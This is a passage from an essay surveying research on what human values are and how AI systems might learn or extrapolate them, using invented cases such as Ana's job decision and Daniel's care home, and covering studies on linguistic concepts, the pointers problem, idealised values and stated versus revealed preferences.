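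Millidge uses this to explain behaviour that is hard to explain if people maximise a utility function. People hold contradictory values because nothing forces the concepts to be consistent. They act against their professed values because older reward circuits still respond to temptation, and because habits of thought can outlast the values that formed them. They change their values after a conversation because talking changes the concepts.

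A made-up calculation shows how this last effect could work. Suppose Ana's feeling about the job abroad is the sum of her feelings about related ideas, each multiplied by how closely she associates that idea with the job.

| Idea | Ana's feeling about it | Closeness to the job at first | Closeness after a month of talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | +5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Abandoning her family | −10 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
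| Resulting feeling about the job | | +1 | −2 |

During that month her mother mentions the job and abandonment together every day. Ana learns nothing new about the job, and her feelings about independence and abandonment don't change, but she now dislikes the idea of going. Millidge thinks most propaganda works this way. He also thinks people need the mechanism, because nobody can evaluate every new thing from scratch. The same mechanism may explain Taylor's claim about articulation, since a new description changes which ideas Ana associates with the job.

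The hypothesis is fairly encouraging for one part of AI alignment. If people get their value concepts by predicting language, a model that predicts the same language should form similar concepts. Millidge expected it to be harder to make an AI act on those concepts and to protect them from manipulation. He also saw an advantage over humans, since an AI without hunger or lust could live by the values people profess rather than the ones they act on.

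The steps fit some values better than others. Hardly anyone could come to care about democracy without hearing people talk about it. But babies cling to their parents long before they can predict a sentence about families, so Ana's attachment to her family probably began with something like Sarma and Hay's care system, and she later learned a name and a set of duties for it through language. A language model could learn from text what "family" and "independence" mean to people in general, but the numbers in the table are specific to Ana.

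### Are the concepts really linguistic?

Steven Byrnes, whose work on the brain was among Millidge's inspirations, liked the project but saw no reason to privilege words over wordless concepts. People can easily value one meaning of an ambiguous word and not another. Someone can admire pride in the sense of self-respect and despise it in the sense of arrogance, so these feelings must attach to something other than the word. Byrnes added that some people have trouble putting their values into words, and that inner speech plays a larger part in some minds than in others. He limited the objection to theories of humans, and was open to the idea that linguistic concepts are enough to point a language model at the right things.

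Byrnes also doubted that social approval belongs in a different category from food. He said that his own social drives and circumstances had led him to think it good to act with integrity, and that he now feels some motivation to do so even when he is sure nobody would catch him doing otherwise. This supports Millidge's third step, in which a concept becomes rewarding in itself, but the explanation works equally well if the concept of integrity is wordless.

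Millidge accepted the point about words and replied that he had used "linguistic" to mean abstract, high-level representations in the cortex. He still thought that these mostly match the concepts language expresses and that language helps to shape them.

This concession rules out both versions of the constitutive claim, the one that requires a sentence for each value and the one that requires only a general command of language. If abstract representations are enough, a creature that forms them without language can have values, and whether any animal does so is a question for psychologists. Language would also not be what makes a human value definite, since Ana's feeling about the job would already follow from her concepts and their positions before she said a word about it.

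The surviving claim is that most of people's abstract values would be different, or missing, if they had not grown up among speakers. The evidence from aphasia does not count against this, since it concerns adults who grew up with language. The claim is plausible for fairness to strangers but much less so for love of one's children. If true, it also gives some support to learning about values from text, since writing would contain many of the distinctions that people's values depend on. LaCroix's case for linguistic communication does not depend on this claim.

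Jan Kulveit, another alignment researcher, objected that evolution had to give people strong drives for things such as status and reproduction, and that these remain active when people are well fed. In his view, values learned from talk are therefore never the only things that motivate people. Millidge agreed about the drives but replied that they work through learned concepts. For example, people everywhere seek status, but they do so by living up to whatever their own society admires.

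Kulveit's more troubling point was that the part of the mind that talks also keeps track of social rules, and the ideas it repeats may be those that spread best, whether or not they are good for the people who repeat them. An AI that learned values from speech could end up serving those ideas instead of human beings, and a very capable one might spread them further. He had noticed verbal frameworks take over a real feeling, as when someone who cares about others comes to believe that the best way to care is to recruit people to a movement. Millidge answered that this need not be bad, because any outside goal has to draw on some inner drive to motivate anyone.

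They may both be right. A person's compassion has to take some form, and a movement may give it a good one or a bad one. But Kulveit's warning undermines Millidge's hope for an AI that acts on the values people profess, because it gives a reason to expect those values to differ systematically from people's other values. A sentence like "Family comes first" spreads easily. Ana may say it because it is true of her or because everyone around her says it, and an AI that has read a million similar sentences can predict it equally well in either case. People also copy what others do, but Ana can repeat the sentence without losing the overtime pay she gives up by going home on 300 evenings.

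Even an assistant that could read Ana's concepts directly would still have to decide which of her feelings to act on. In the invented table, she is mildly in favour of the job before her mother's month of talk and against it afterwards. Both feelings are definite, even if she has put neither into words.

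## 2020 to 2026: extending a person's values to situations never observed

Ana's assistant has never seen her live apart from her family, so any advice it gives about the job abroad goes beyond its record of her. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a paper on AI systems in situations unlike their training data, calls this task "value extrapolation". The paper counts the task as done when a reward function remains valid in a new context, but what would make it valid depends on what a value is.

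### What each view lets the assistant conclude

On the behavioural view, extrapolating means picking one of the many functions that fit the record and applying it to the new case. Every *w* from 0 to 1 fits Ana's evenings. If the assistant's designers treat all these weights as equally likely, the average is one half, and a day in her present job is worth 2 × ½ − 1 = 0, the same as a day abroad. If they assume from other people's records that the average is 0.7, a day in her present job is worth 0.4 more. The 300 evenings don't affect either result. The designers could have the assistant report a range instead, as Varian's bounds do for shoppers, but the range runs from −1 to 1, which includes both answers.

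Behavioural methods do much better when the designers know which values could matter. In the firefighting simulation by Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, each agent gave fixed weights to two values. For an agent with weights of 0.2 and 0.8, the method inferred 0.201 and 0.800. The learned values predicted over 99% of the agents' preferences, even between random courses of action that the demonstrations had not covered. The method did extrapolate, but it had only two weights to find for each agent, and the designers knew which two values to look for. Stanley and colleagues rely on similar conditions when they conclude that the values behind a choice can be recovered from the choice itself.

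Ana's record is harder to interpret because two explanations fit it equally well. In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) gave language models records of this kind, each containing 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user. In one example, the user always prefers an AI tool that avoids harming people and adapts to its users over a tool that corrects its past errors and never adapts. The model then has to predict whether the user would choose a tool that avoids harming people but never adapts or one that corrects its past errors and does adapt.

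Nine models predicted the choice that fits the moral value only 30% of the time. They did no better with forty examples than with five, as expected when every example pairs the same two features. Telling the models to follow the deeper value raised the figure to 33%, and asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better. It is also unclear whether 30% is a bad score, because the record supports both predictions, and Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that deep values do not always guide choices. The experiment did show that these models leaned towards surface features when the record favoured neither explanation, so an assistant built on one of them might well advise Ana about her commute.

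On the internalist view, extrapolating means estimating a hidden state and working out what follows from it. Suppose the assistant starts by giving the family explanation a probability of 60%, the road 30% and habit 10%. All three predict the evenings equally well, so observing them doesn't change these probabilities. But an internalist can also use evidence that isn't a choice. Suppose Ana's watch records a racing pulse on her drive to work in the dark, and that this happens to 90% of people who hate driving at night and 30% of everyone else.

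| Explanation | Before the pulse reading | Chance of a racing pulse | After the pulse reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | 60% | 30% | 38% |
| Dark road | 30% | 90% | 56% |
| Habit | 10% | 30% | 6% |

The assistant should now lean towards recommending the job, but tell Ana that it is far from sure. The starting figures are still assumptions, but further evidence can correct them, and there is a fact about Ana that makes the estimate right or wrong.

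If the constitutive claim is true, the assistant can extrapolate Ana's values only to situations she can represent. Beyond that, she has no value to estimate, and an assistant that answered confidently would be inventing one and attributing it to her, so it should explain the situation and ask her. On the looser reading of the claim, Ana may already have a definite value about the job that the assistant can estimate, but on the strict reading the assistant must first help her put it into words.

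Asking Ana is also difficult, because she may adopt the words of the question. The assistant could describe the job once as two years away from her family and once as two years without the dark road, and see whether she gives the same answer. If she doesn't, a defender of the constitutive claim will say she had not yet settled the matter, and an internalist will say at least one description misled her. Both would tell the assistant to keep talking to her.

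### What a person's values refer to

Some situations are so new that a person has no concepts for them. The alignment researcher John Wentworth gives the example of genetic engineering, which might not fit into a premodern thinker's picture of the world at all. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he argues that this is part of a wider difficulty. People mostly value things they infer, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness, rather than the light and sound that reach their senses. Statisticians call such inferred quantities *latent variables*.

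Ana wants her daughter to be happy, not just to look happy on a video call. She would want this even if she could never find out whether her daughter was happy. But "my daughter's happiness" is an item in Ana's model of the world, and an AI has a different model. The *pointers problem* is to find out what, if anything, in the world or in the AI's model corresponds to the items that a person's values are about.

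Wentworth imagines an AI that shows him pictures from possible worlds and asks him to rank the worlds. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a remote country. If the pictures don't show it, he ranks that world as highly as a similar one without a genocide. If a news photograph shows mass graves, he ranks that world low. The AI may conclude that he wants genocides kept out of the news. His rankings express his *estimate* of how good each world is, and the AI has learned what affects the estimate.

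The problem is harder when a person values something that doesn't exist, as when she wants ghosts to be happy. An AI that adopts her model of the world will make bad predictions, but a better model contains no ghosts whose happiness the AI could promote. Abram Demski, from whose posts Wentworth took the problem's name, replied that people already have experience with finding out that things they value don't exist. He wanted an AI to learn which ways of handling such discoveries people would endorse, instead of following a rule imposed by its designers. This seems right, but it makes the extrapolation depend on people's values about how to revise their values, which the AI must also learn.

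The pointers problem is a difficulty for the behavioural view. Wentworth cares about the happiness of people whom none of his choices will ever affect, so nobody can infer from his choices how much he cares. A behaviourist could ask what he would choose if he could affect them, but nobody will ever observe that choice. Language does not remove the problem, because Ana's words also refer to things as she understands them. When she says she doesn't want to "abandon" her family, the assistant still has to work out whether monthly visits would count as abandoning them.

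Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, showed how neglecting a person's view of a situation leads to errors about her values. In their example, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through an unlocked building, but she thinks the building is locked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

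They turned this into a set of mazes with two goals and some shortcuts that not every walker notices. A simulated walker who missed the shortcuts reached her preferred goal in only one maze out of three. A standard method of inverse reinforcement learning confidently inferred that she preferred the other goal. A method that estimated how she saw the maze along with her preferences identified the right goal. When 100 people watched replays of the same walks, their judgements were closer to the second method's. Similarly, if Ana never knew that her employer ran a late bus, we cannot tell from her evenings whether she would have taken it.

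There is also a partial solution to the pointers problem. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents who make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different concepts. They ask when the first agent can be sure that her concept is a function of the second agent's, whatever concepts the second agent uses. They prove that two conditions on her concept are needed and are together sufficient:

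1. It accounts for everything the observations have in common. Once we know its value, one observation tells us nothing more about another.
2. Each observation is enough to work out its value.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close to meeting both conditions. We can learn it from any sizeable portion of the gas, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the molecules in one portion from those in a distant one. The proof is intuitive. If we can learn the temperature from each of two separate observations, they have it in common. The second agent's concepts must explain everything the observations have in common, so they must include the temperature.

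The theorem also holds approximately, which matters because few everyday concepts would meet the conditions exactly. "My daughter is at home" might come close, since her voice and her shoes by the door are each enough to show it. "Abandoning my family" probably doesn't, because no single phone call or missed birthday settles whether Ana has done it. The assistant might still understand what she means, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Neither condition involves language, so an agent without speech could have concepts that an AI is guaranteed to be able to translate.

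### Learning about one's own values

Ana may be wrong about what she values, even if the assistant understands her concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *We Don't Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap*, start from everyday remarks in which people report mistaken beliefs about their own values, such as when someone says she thought she wanted something but was disappointed once she tried it. They propose that people learn about their values much as they learn about anything else, and that the evidence comes from reward signals in the brain, such as enjoyment and disgust.

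Their example is a person who tries escamoles, a Mexican dish, enjoys them, and concludes that they are good. Then someone tells her that they are ant larvae, and she feels disgust and lowers her estimate of how good they are. Someone else tells her that they are healthy. This gives her no new feeling, but she already believes that she values health, so she raises her estimate again. Finally, she reflects that she would feel disgust at eating any insect, so her disgust is weak evidence about escamoles in particular, and she partly discounts it.

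On this internalist account, a person's values are a structure in her mind, and her statements and choices are only proxies for it. This gives the assistant a reason to treat "my family comes first" as Ana's best guess about her values. It also explains how she could learn something about the job from a trial week abroad that no questioning would have revealed.

But such guesses may have nothing to be right or wrong about. When a teenager gives up an ideal, one could say that her values have changed rather than that she has discovered what they were all along. In a follow-up, *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter* (2024), Wentworth and Lorell compare values to a computer-generated object on a television screen. The object exists nowhere else, but viewers can learn about it because a single object accounts for many images. Similarly, a person's values are "a thing" to the extent that one consistent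 valuation compactly summarises the reward signals in her brain. Her values have changed if summarising those signals takes one valuation for her teens and another for her thirties, but if a single valuation covers both periods, only her beliefs about her values have changed.

This test of determinacy doesn't require language, and people could fail it. Wentworth and Lorell say that a person whose reward signals don't compress in this way has no values. Suppose Ana feels content at dinner, lonely on a weekend course and relieved when a colleague drives. A single valuation, positive for time with family and negative for night driving, could account for all three feelings. If her feelings about identical weekends varied with no pattern, no valuation that accounted for them would be shorter than a list of the feelings.

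The test is less helpful for situations Ana has never been in. Two valuations may summarise her past feelings equally well and still differ on two years abroad. *Humans aren't agents*, an online essay on value learning, argues that this is the normal case. A thermostat seems to want the house at a set temperature. If someone blocks the vents to the upper floor, the thermostat does nothing to unblock them, and now seems to want only the ground floor at that temperature. Each description works in some range of environments, but neither is what the thermostat *really* wants. A description that covers more environments has to be more mechanical.

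According to the essay, people are like thermostats in that what they seem to want depends on their environment. Its author would have seemed to want fresh fruit and vegetables in the environment where humans evolved, and seems to want Doritos in a modern shop. Likewise, "Ana values family dinners" might describe her well in her home town but not abroad. One reader objected that people, unlike thermostats, can reflect on their own desires, so a good model of those desires has to include this ability. This difference gives Ana's own view of herself a role in deciding between descriptions of her values. But if Wentworth and Lorell are right, her reflections are also guesses about what she values.

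### Deriving one value from another

The assistant may not need a separate observation for every value. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2023), the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx notes that he values not having a scorpion in his bedroom, although he has never had occasion to show it. He is also confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, feels the same way. Predicting such values is part of the value generalisation problem.

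Statistics can solve parts of this problem. Spotify predicts whether a listener will like a band she has never heard, and researchers have proposed predicting incapacitated patients' wishes in a similar way. De Font-Reaulx doubts that statistical prediction works for highly personal situations, or for technologies and catastrophes without precedent. He thinks people can make predictions in such cases because they know how values depend on one another. For example, the cousin presumably values his health and knows that scorpions sting.

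His proposal is that the value of an outcome *o* is its intrinsic value, *r*(*o*), plus the difference it makes to other outcomes *x* that the person values:

V(*o*) = *r*(*o*) + the sum of Impact(*o*, *x*) over all those outcomes

Impact(*o*, *x*) = [V(*x*) × P(*x* if *o*) + V(not *x*) × P(not *x* if *o*)] − [V(*x*) × P(*x* if not *o*) + V(not *x*) × P(not *x* if not *o*)]

The first bracket is how well the person expects to do with regard to *x* if *o* happens, and the second is how well she expects to do if it doesn't. The probabilities are her own and concern what *o* would cause. In his example, Miriam is considering a flu vaccine. Suppose that having the flu is worth −100 to her and not having it 0, and she believes the vaccine cuts her risk from 10% to 4%.

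1. With the vaccine, she expects −100 × 0.04 + 0 × 0.96 = −4.
2. Without it, she expects −100 × 0.10 + 0 × 0.90 = −10.
3. The impact is −4 − (−10) = +6.

If being vaccinated has no intrinsic value for her, it is worth 6. If the injection itself is worth −2 because it hurts, the total is 4. If she believes she is already immune, she expects the vaccine to make no difference to her risk, so it has no instrumental value for her.

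De Font-Reaulx argues that inverse reinforcement learning tends to miss this structure. An algorithm given data on Miriam getting vaccinated may infer that being vaccinated is rewarding in itself. It would then have no basis for inferring that she wants to avoid the flu, and it might recommend the vaccine even if she were immune. A utility function has the same limitation, since it can rank being vaccinated and being free of flu without representing that she wants the first because of the second.

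Whoever applies the formula has to choose outcomes whose values don't overlap. Suppose that 30 of the 100 points Miriam loses by having the flu are for missing a week's work, and that someone also lists missed work as a separate outcome. The sum then adds 30 × 0.06 = 1.8 for missed work that the value of flu already includes, and gives 7.8 instead of 6.

The same calculation works for Ana's job if the assistant knows what she values. Suppose staying close to her daughter is worth 100 to her and growing apart is worth 0, and she thinks two years abroad would lower the chance of staying close from 90% to 75%. That counts 15 against the job. Suppose also that a serious crash on the dark road is worth −400, and she thinks the job would cut the risk from 3% to 1%. That counts 8 in its favour. If nothing else matters, the job is worth −7 overall, so she should stay.

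This can be true of Ana even if she has never thought about the job. If she has definite basic values and beliefs, they determine a value for an outcome that she has never put into words. This is a serious difficulty for the strict constitutive claim, which implies that Macron's cousin has no definite attitude to a scorpion in his bedroom until he formulates one. The looser claim avoids this difficulty because the cousin has a language.

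But the assistant can't learn the 100 or the −400 from Ana's evenings. The formula extends basic values to new outcomes, so the assistant still has to get those basic values from somewhere. The formula also can't predict *r*(*o*) for something entirely new. If living alone in a foreign city turned out to matter to Ana for its own sake, her other values would not have implied it.

Ana's beliefs may also be false. De Font-Reaulx asks whether an AI should help a person smoke if he values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless, and leaves the question open. If Ana overestimates the risk of a crash, the formula gives the job's value to her now, not the value it would have if she knew the true risk.

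### Judging an outcome on meeting it

De Font-Reaulx defines a person's valuation of an outcome as how she would judge it if she encountered it. On this definition, people can value things they have never thought about. The assistant can try to predict that judgment, but there may be several ways to encounter the same outcome, and her judgment could differ between them.

Someone who eats escamoles before learning that they are ant larvae may judge them delicious and stay fond of them, but the same person might never enjoy them if she learned this first. The definition doesn't determine which encounter reveals her value, so she has a definite value only if both encounters lead to the same judgement or if one of them is the right one.

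Ana might judge life abroad good on a sunny walk to work, terrible on her first evening alone, and tolerable after a year in which she has made friends and grown used to Sunday calls. Her judgement might also change if her mother spent a month before the move calling it abandonment. De Font-Reaulx could say that these are judgements of different outcomes, such as "the first evening" and "the second year", and that the value of the job combines them. This accounts for some of the variation, but it doesn't help if two ways of spending the first week would lead her to opposite judgements of the same two years.

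Some outcomes also look different from what they are. If Ana's daughter pretends to be fine on every call, Ana will encounter the outcome but misjudge it, as Wentworth does when he ranks a world from its pictures. Ana can't encounter other outcomes at all, such as what happens to her grandchildren after her death, although she presumably cares about them.

The obvious fix is to ask how Ana would judge the outcome if she knew everything relevant and considered it calmly. This replaces an ordinary encounter with the outcome with an idealised one, and someone has to specify those ideal conditions.

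### When idealised versions of a person disagree

Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) examines the theory that something is valuable for a person if, and because, she would value it after some process of idealisation. Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition relies on such a process. Carlsmith finds the theory attractive because it allows people to be wrong about what to value. For example, a man who devotes himself to his puppy's happiness would stop if he knew that the puppy was an unconscious robot.

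Carlsmith assumes that people have a tangle of desires, habits and intuitions, rather than goals written down somewhere in their brains. If the goals were written down, an AI could read them, add knowledge and check that they stayed the same. The idealisation is instead supposed to turn the tangle into coherent values. Since the person's true values are whatever comes out of this process, nobody can choose the process by checking whether it preserves them. Carlsmith considers three ways of choosing it.

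One way to extend a person's values is to give her all the relevant information, whatever she thinks about it. But her resulting values may depend on the order in which she learns things. She would also need a mind much larger than a human one. Carlsmith imagines his own informed self as a being with a brain the size of a galaxy. It wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light, for reasons it cannot explain to him, and says that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doubts that there is an answer to whether this being is right about what is valuable for him.

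Another option is to use the process the person herself favours, but she may be undecided or mistaken about that too. The last option is to use the process she would favour if idealised, which is circular. Requiring that the resulting person approve of the process does not help much, because successful brainwashing would also meet that requirement.

Carlsmith gives the example of a novel that regularly turns altruists into egoists without containing any falsehood or logical error. An altruist learns that it would do the same to him. He now sees the novel as brainwashing, but would see it as a revelation after reading it. No fact about the world determines whether his idealised self has read the novel.

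Suppose Ana could prepare for her decision by living for a month with a friend who moved abroad and flourished, and for a month with another who regrets the years she missed with her children. Ana would learn the same facts whichever visit came first. If she would take the job after one order of visits and refuse it after the other, and neither order is better, then there is no fact about what the ideal Ana would want. This would be indeterminacy rather than underdetermination, because even a complete scan of her brain and unlimited computing power would only show that both results are possible.

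Carlsmith's argument doesn't show that this often happens. He allows that different processes might converge, and may agree on a great deal even if they don't. For example, none of his plausible idealised selves would want to spend its life eating bricks. Similarly, every plausible idealised Ana would probably reject a job that permanently cut her off from her daughter. An assistant could act on the values these versions of her share and leave the rest to Ana.

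For the rest, he thinks people have to create their values by choosing, and can't discover them by investigating what they would want in other circumstances. A defender of the constitutive claim will welcome this, because it makes explaining and asking the right policy in such cases. But the argument gives language no special role. Ana can speak and may still have no definite value here, and she could create one by getting on the plane without saying anything.

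### People who cannot speak

The advice to explain and ask fails completely for infants and for people with profound intellectual disabilities who neither speak nor understand speech. The constitutive claim seems to imply that an AI has nothing to learn from them, which is hard to believe, since parents and carers learn a lot about what such people want.

Daniel, an invented man, has never used or understood words. He relaxes when one of his carers, Rosa, comes into the room, and he pulls away from most other people. His care home is closing, and he could move either to a home where Rosa would still look after him or to one where he would have a larger room. On the behavioural view, an assistant can extrapolate from whom he approaches and avoids. On the internalist view, it can also use his breathing, face and sleep to estimate how attached he is to Rosa and how he would feel without her.

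A defender of the constitutive claim can best reply by separating values from preferences, feelings and needs. Daniel has all three, and an assistant can learn about them without language and should take them as seriously as anyone else's. The defender denies only that there is a further fact about, say, whether he would put loyalty to Rosa above his own comfort. On this view, carers should decide by what is good for him and shouldn't pretend to carry out a judgement he never made.

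Carlsmith's essay offers some support for this reply. He asks whether someone deciding whether to put down a dog, Fido, should consult a version of Fido with full information and a gigantic mind. It seems strange to give that creature much authority over what the actual dog values. It would seem similarly strange to give an idealised, talking Daniel much authority over what the actual Daniel values, since the idealised Daniel's opinions would come largely from whatever the designers added. The reply also guards against relatives attributing their own wishes to Daniel.

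But it makes the constitutive claim much less relevant to extrapolation. Nobody has observed Daniel in either home, but the assistant can still reasonably conclude that he would be happier with Rosa. If his attachment explains why he would prefer one home to the other, it is a value in the sense of something that matters to him about the options. The defender can deny this only by reserving the word "value" for attitudes that a person can reflect on, as Frankfurt's addict reflects on his craving. Much of what the assistant needs to know about Ana, such as how badly she would miss her daughter, is not of that kind either.

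The evidential claim is more plausible. Suppose Rosa always puts on music when she arrives. Daniel's carers can't ask him whether he likes her or the music, and the two always occur together in his record, as dinner and the dark road do in Ana's evenings. They can ask another carer to put on the same music and watch how Daniel responds. A few such trials might settle this question, but there will be many other questions that a speaker could answer in a sentence.

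Infants may have fairly definite concepts before they learn the words for them. Wentworth and Lorell note that babies learn new words from only a handful of examples. They infer that babies must have done nearly all the work of identifying what a word could refer to before they hear it. If so, an infant can want the ball, as distinct from its colour or its place on the floor, before she learns the word.

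An infant will also usually be able to say later what she thinks of her parents' decisions, so a defender of the constitutive claim can advise them to keep her options open until then. That advice doesn't help with Daniel, because his home is closing now and he will never be able to say what he thinks of the decisions made for him.

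## 2022 to 2026: whether an AI learns values better from words or from conduct

Daniel's carers can tell that he would rather stay with Rosa, but they will never learn as much from his behaviour as a speaker could tell them in an afternoon. LaCroix thinks AI systems face the same limit. He argued in a 2022 preprint that robust value alignment requires linguistic communication, and published a revised version in *Philosophical Studies* as *The Linguistic Dead Zone of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (2024). Economists call someone who delegates a task the *principal* and whoever carries it out the *agent*. In those terms, his main argument runs roughly as follows:

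1. What goes wrong between principals and agents comes mainly from unequal information, not from conflicting interests.
2. Aligning an AI with a person is a problem of this kind, with the person as principal and the AI as agent.
3. Only passing on information can solve a problem of unequal information, and more complex problems need richer ways of passing it on.
4. Language is uniquely rich, because its words combine into sentences of any degree of detail.
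5. So alignment in complex situations needs language.

The claim about unequal information comes from economic theory. If a mechanic could hide nothing from a car owner, she could write a contract that made him do exactly what she would have done herself, even if he cared only about money. Two parties who want the same thing can still fail to get it. In one of LaCroix's examples, the principal picks a number, the agent has to guess it, and both win only if the guess is right.

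In the guessing game, the number exists before the agent guesses it, so LaCroix is clearly defending a version of the evidential claim. If Ana had no definite value until she put it into words, there would be no number to guess yet, and she would not be hiding anything from her assistant. The constitutive claim would therefore undermine his argument, which assumes that people already have something to communicate.

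LaCroix deliberately leaves "robust" vague. Alignment comes in degrees, and he calls it robust when it is close enough to perfect for what is at stake. A grocer who picks slightly unripe bananas may be aligned well enough, but an AI that helps Ana decide whether to spend two years away from her family needs to be more closely aligned. He uses "necessary" in the ordinary logical sense, meaning that robust alignment is impossible without language, but language doesn't guarantee it.

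### From useful to necessary

LaCroix says his arguments at least make it plausible that language is "highly valuable" for aligning values. This weaker claim is hard to dispute. To show that language is "necessary", he needs the premise that complex information requires a complex means of communication, and that premise is doubtful.

Simple signals can add up to a complex message. Twenty yes-or-no answers, each given with a nod or a shake of the head, can distinguish more than a million possibilities. Suppose Ana's assistant could set the terms of each evening, with a taxi home after overtime and a bonus of known worth to her. She would stay late if the bonus was worth more to her than *w* and go home if it was worth less. Each evening could halve the possible range of *w*, so seven evenings would locate it to within one hundredth, provided she made no mistakes.

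LaCroix could reply that the assistant has to know what to vary. If Ana goes home to get away from her boss, the assistant won't learn that from seven evenings with taxis and bonuses, but it might from one sentence. He also points out that asking is faster than watching, that nobody can wait to observe enough behaviour when the stakes are high, and that values may change in the meantime. He mentions in his preprint that words can refer to things that are not present, which matters even more here. Ana can talk about spending two years abroad, which nobody could stage for her.

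What she says about them is a forecast, though, and she may be a poor forecaster. The comparison with the mechanic fails here, because the mechanic knows what is wrong with the car even though the owner does not. Ana may not know whether the dinners or the dark road matter more to her. If so, she and the assistant lack the same information, and they cannot get it by exchanging messages.

LaCroix rejects inverse reinforcement learning as an alternative because many reward functions fit any behaviour, but many also fit anything a person says. He also considers a device that reads a person's values directly from the brain, which would seem to make language unnecessary. He answers in a footnote that if people think in a mental language, the device would still use a linguistic system. This greatly broadens his claim, since someone lying in a scanner is not communicating. By this standard, Daniel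 might have all the language that alignment needs, although he has never understood a word. The answer also fails if some values are feelings attached to concepts, as Sotala proposed, because feelings don't have the structure of sentences.

LaCroix's argument therefore supports the evidential claim as a practical matter. Language is the easiest way to learn most values, and often the only available way to ask about situations that nobody can arrange. The argument does not show that learning values without language is impossible.

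### Telling, showing and being asked

In 2023 Theodore Sumers and colleagues tested when people teach better with words than with examples. Participants taught each other concepts about simple objects, some in words and others by giving examples. In the first experiment, with 416 participants, language conveyed complex concepts better than examples did. In a second, with 568 participants, the researchers hid features such as shape and colour from the teachers, which severely impaired teaching in words but not teaching by example. They concluded that language conveys the rule itself, whereas learners have to infer it from examples.

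A rule helps a learner extrapolate because it covers objects the learner has not been shown. But the experimenters had told these teachers the rule. Ana has to work out her own rule before she can state it, and the two years abroad differ from her evenings far more than one coloured shape differs from another.

In the same year, Belinda Li and co-workers addressed part of this problem by having a language model interview people instead of asking them to write instructions. The interviews covered topics such as which articles a person would like and when it is acceptable to break a moral rule. The answers were often more informative than instructions people wrote themselves or examples they labelled, and users reported that the questions raised considerations they had not thought of. The researchers tested the model's predictions on new cases from the same topics the interviews had covered.

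In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment of this kind with 400 people. Each participant first wrote a description of the feed they wanted on the social network Bluesky. Some then answered a language model's questions about what the feed was for, which topics belonged in it and what would spoil it. The others received similar guidance but revised their descriptions alone. A program used the resulting texts to filter and rank real posts.

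After an interview, 48% of participants preferred the new feed to the one based on their first description, 29% preferred the old one and 23% had no preference. Participants who had revised their descriptions alone were split almost evenly. The interview helped most when the first description had left out preferences particular to the user. For example, someone who asks for "funny posts" may not have considered how much sarcasm she can tolerate.

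Every feed in this experiment came from users' words, so the result shows that asking good questions works better than relying on unaided statements, not that words are better evidence than conduct. The posts were new to the users but covered subjects they had just described.

The interviews may also have created preferences rather than uncovered them. Popowski and colleagues describe people's first thoughts about a feed as vague and unstable, and say that a preference often becomes clear only when someone sees a particular post. A woman asked about sarcasm may be forming her view as she answers. The participants did then judge actual posts, not just their own descriptions, but they did so straight after the interview. In the poster experiment, students who had given reasons were less satisfied weeks later, and the same could be true here.

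### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have an enormous record of their users' conduct. In 2023 Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for two minutes. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared this ranking with what users said they wanted. In February 2023 the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the ten that Twitter's algorithm would have shown first, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. They mixed the two sets and asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

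Users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher overall than the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 lower than the chronological set's political tweets. The algorithm's political tweets were also much angrier. Yet Twitter's experiments had found that people spend more time on the site when the algorithm picks the tweets.

This is the smoker's case on a large scale, and judging the algorithm requires the same kind of normative assumption. Milli and colleagues lean towards trusting the answers, because people reflect more when giving them.

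Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets that each user had rated highest. It was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's feed, mostly because it dropped tweets from the user's political opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the opponents were about as common as in the algorithm's feed, so a feed based on users' stated preferences can be less angry without treating the two sides more fairly.

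The third feed ranked about twenty tweets that the user had already rated, whereas Twitter's algorithm had to predict reactions to tweets the user might never have seen. The experiment is good evidence that ranking by words and ranking by clicks select different tweets, but it does not test which is the better guide to a tweet that nobody has rated.

*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found an even wider gap among young adults who arranged their own news feeds. Randomly ordered feeds were closer to the engagement-maximising feed than the participants' feeds were. If the participants' choices had been unrelated to engagement, both should have been about equally close to it. The participants' feeds contained a similar amount of material from opposing political views, so the one-sidedness of Milli and colleagues' third feed may not be typical.

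But arranging a feed is also conduct, and a person could do it with photographs, without using words. Unlike someone clicking, she considers the whole feed before deciding, so part of the apparent advantage of words in these studies may come from reflection. A behaviourist could accept the finding and give more weight to careful choices than to quick ones.

### Simulating a person from an interview

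A more direct test of what words convey is to give a language model a person's account of herself and see whether it can predict her. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) did this with 1,052 American adults in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. An AI interviewed each of them for about two hours about their lives and opinions. They also answered survey questions and played five games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with another player.

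The researchers then told a language model to answer and play as each person would. They varied what the model knew about the person and left out the answer it had to predict. In a recent revision of the paper, which used Claude Opus 5.5, the results were:

| What the model knew | Survey answers it got right | Average error in the games, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender, race and similar facts | 60.4% | 0.27 |
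| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
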